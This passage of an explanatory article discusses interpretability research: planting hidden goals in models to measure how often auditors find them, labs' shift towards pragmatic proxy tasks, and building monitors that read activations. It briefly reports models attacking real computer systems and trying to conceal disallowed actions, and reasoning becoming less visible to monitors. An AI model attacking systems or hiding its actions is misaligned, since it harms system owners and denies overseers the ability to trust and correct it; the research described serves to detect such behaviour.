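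Researchers can estimate d more directly by planting problems. In one experiment described in Google DeepMind's post, Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Repeating this with many goals would give a detection rate for a defined population of goals. Goals that arise by themselves may be harder to find than planted ones, so the rate would still need to be used cautiously. But it would support a safety claim better than the share of features with good labels does.

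### The change in research priorities

Google DeepMind's team wrote in its December 2025 post that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. Near-complete understanding still seemed a long way off. Autoencoders still left significant errors, and interventions were hard to interpret because the network compensated for them.

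The team now judges research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. Examples include finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers start with the simplest method and try complicated ones only if it fails. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says autoencoders did well at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

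Google DeepMind's researchers call complete explanation one bet among several and don't claim it is impossible. They think it should be judged by its results on tasks rather than by how accurately it reconstructs activations.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

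His reasons are mostly about new needs. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

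These changes are judgements about which research will pay off soonest, so they are weak evidence that networks have no short description. Over the same period, some researchers have become more optimistic about complete explanation. Cammarata, for example, thinks the prospects are far better than he feared, because researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a dictionary. Barez and colleagues treat the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches as orientations with different goals. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

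As researchers move towards monitoring, they also need different success rates. A monitor's targets are conversations or actions, and the important rates are the share of harmful ones it catches and the share of harmless ones it flags. Estimating the second rate still requires a random sample of ordinary use. Harmful cases may be too rare to appear in that sample, so researchers will also need planted cases or records of real incidents to estimate the first.
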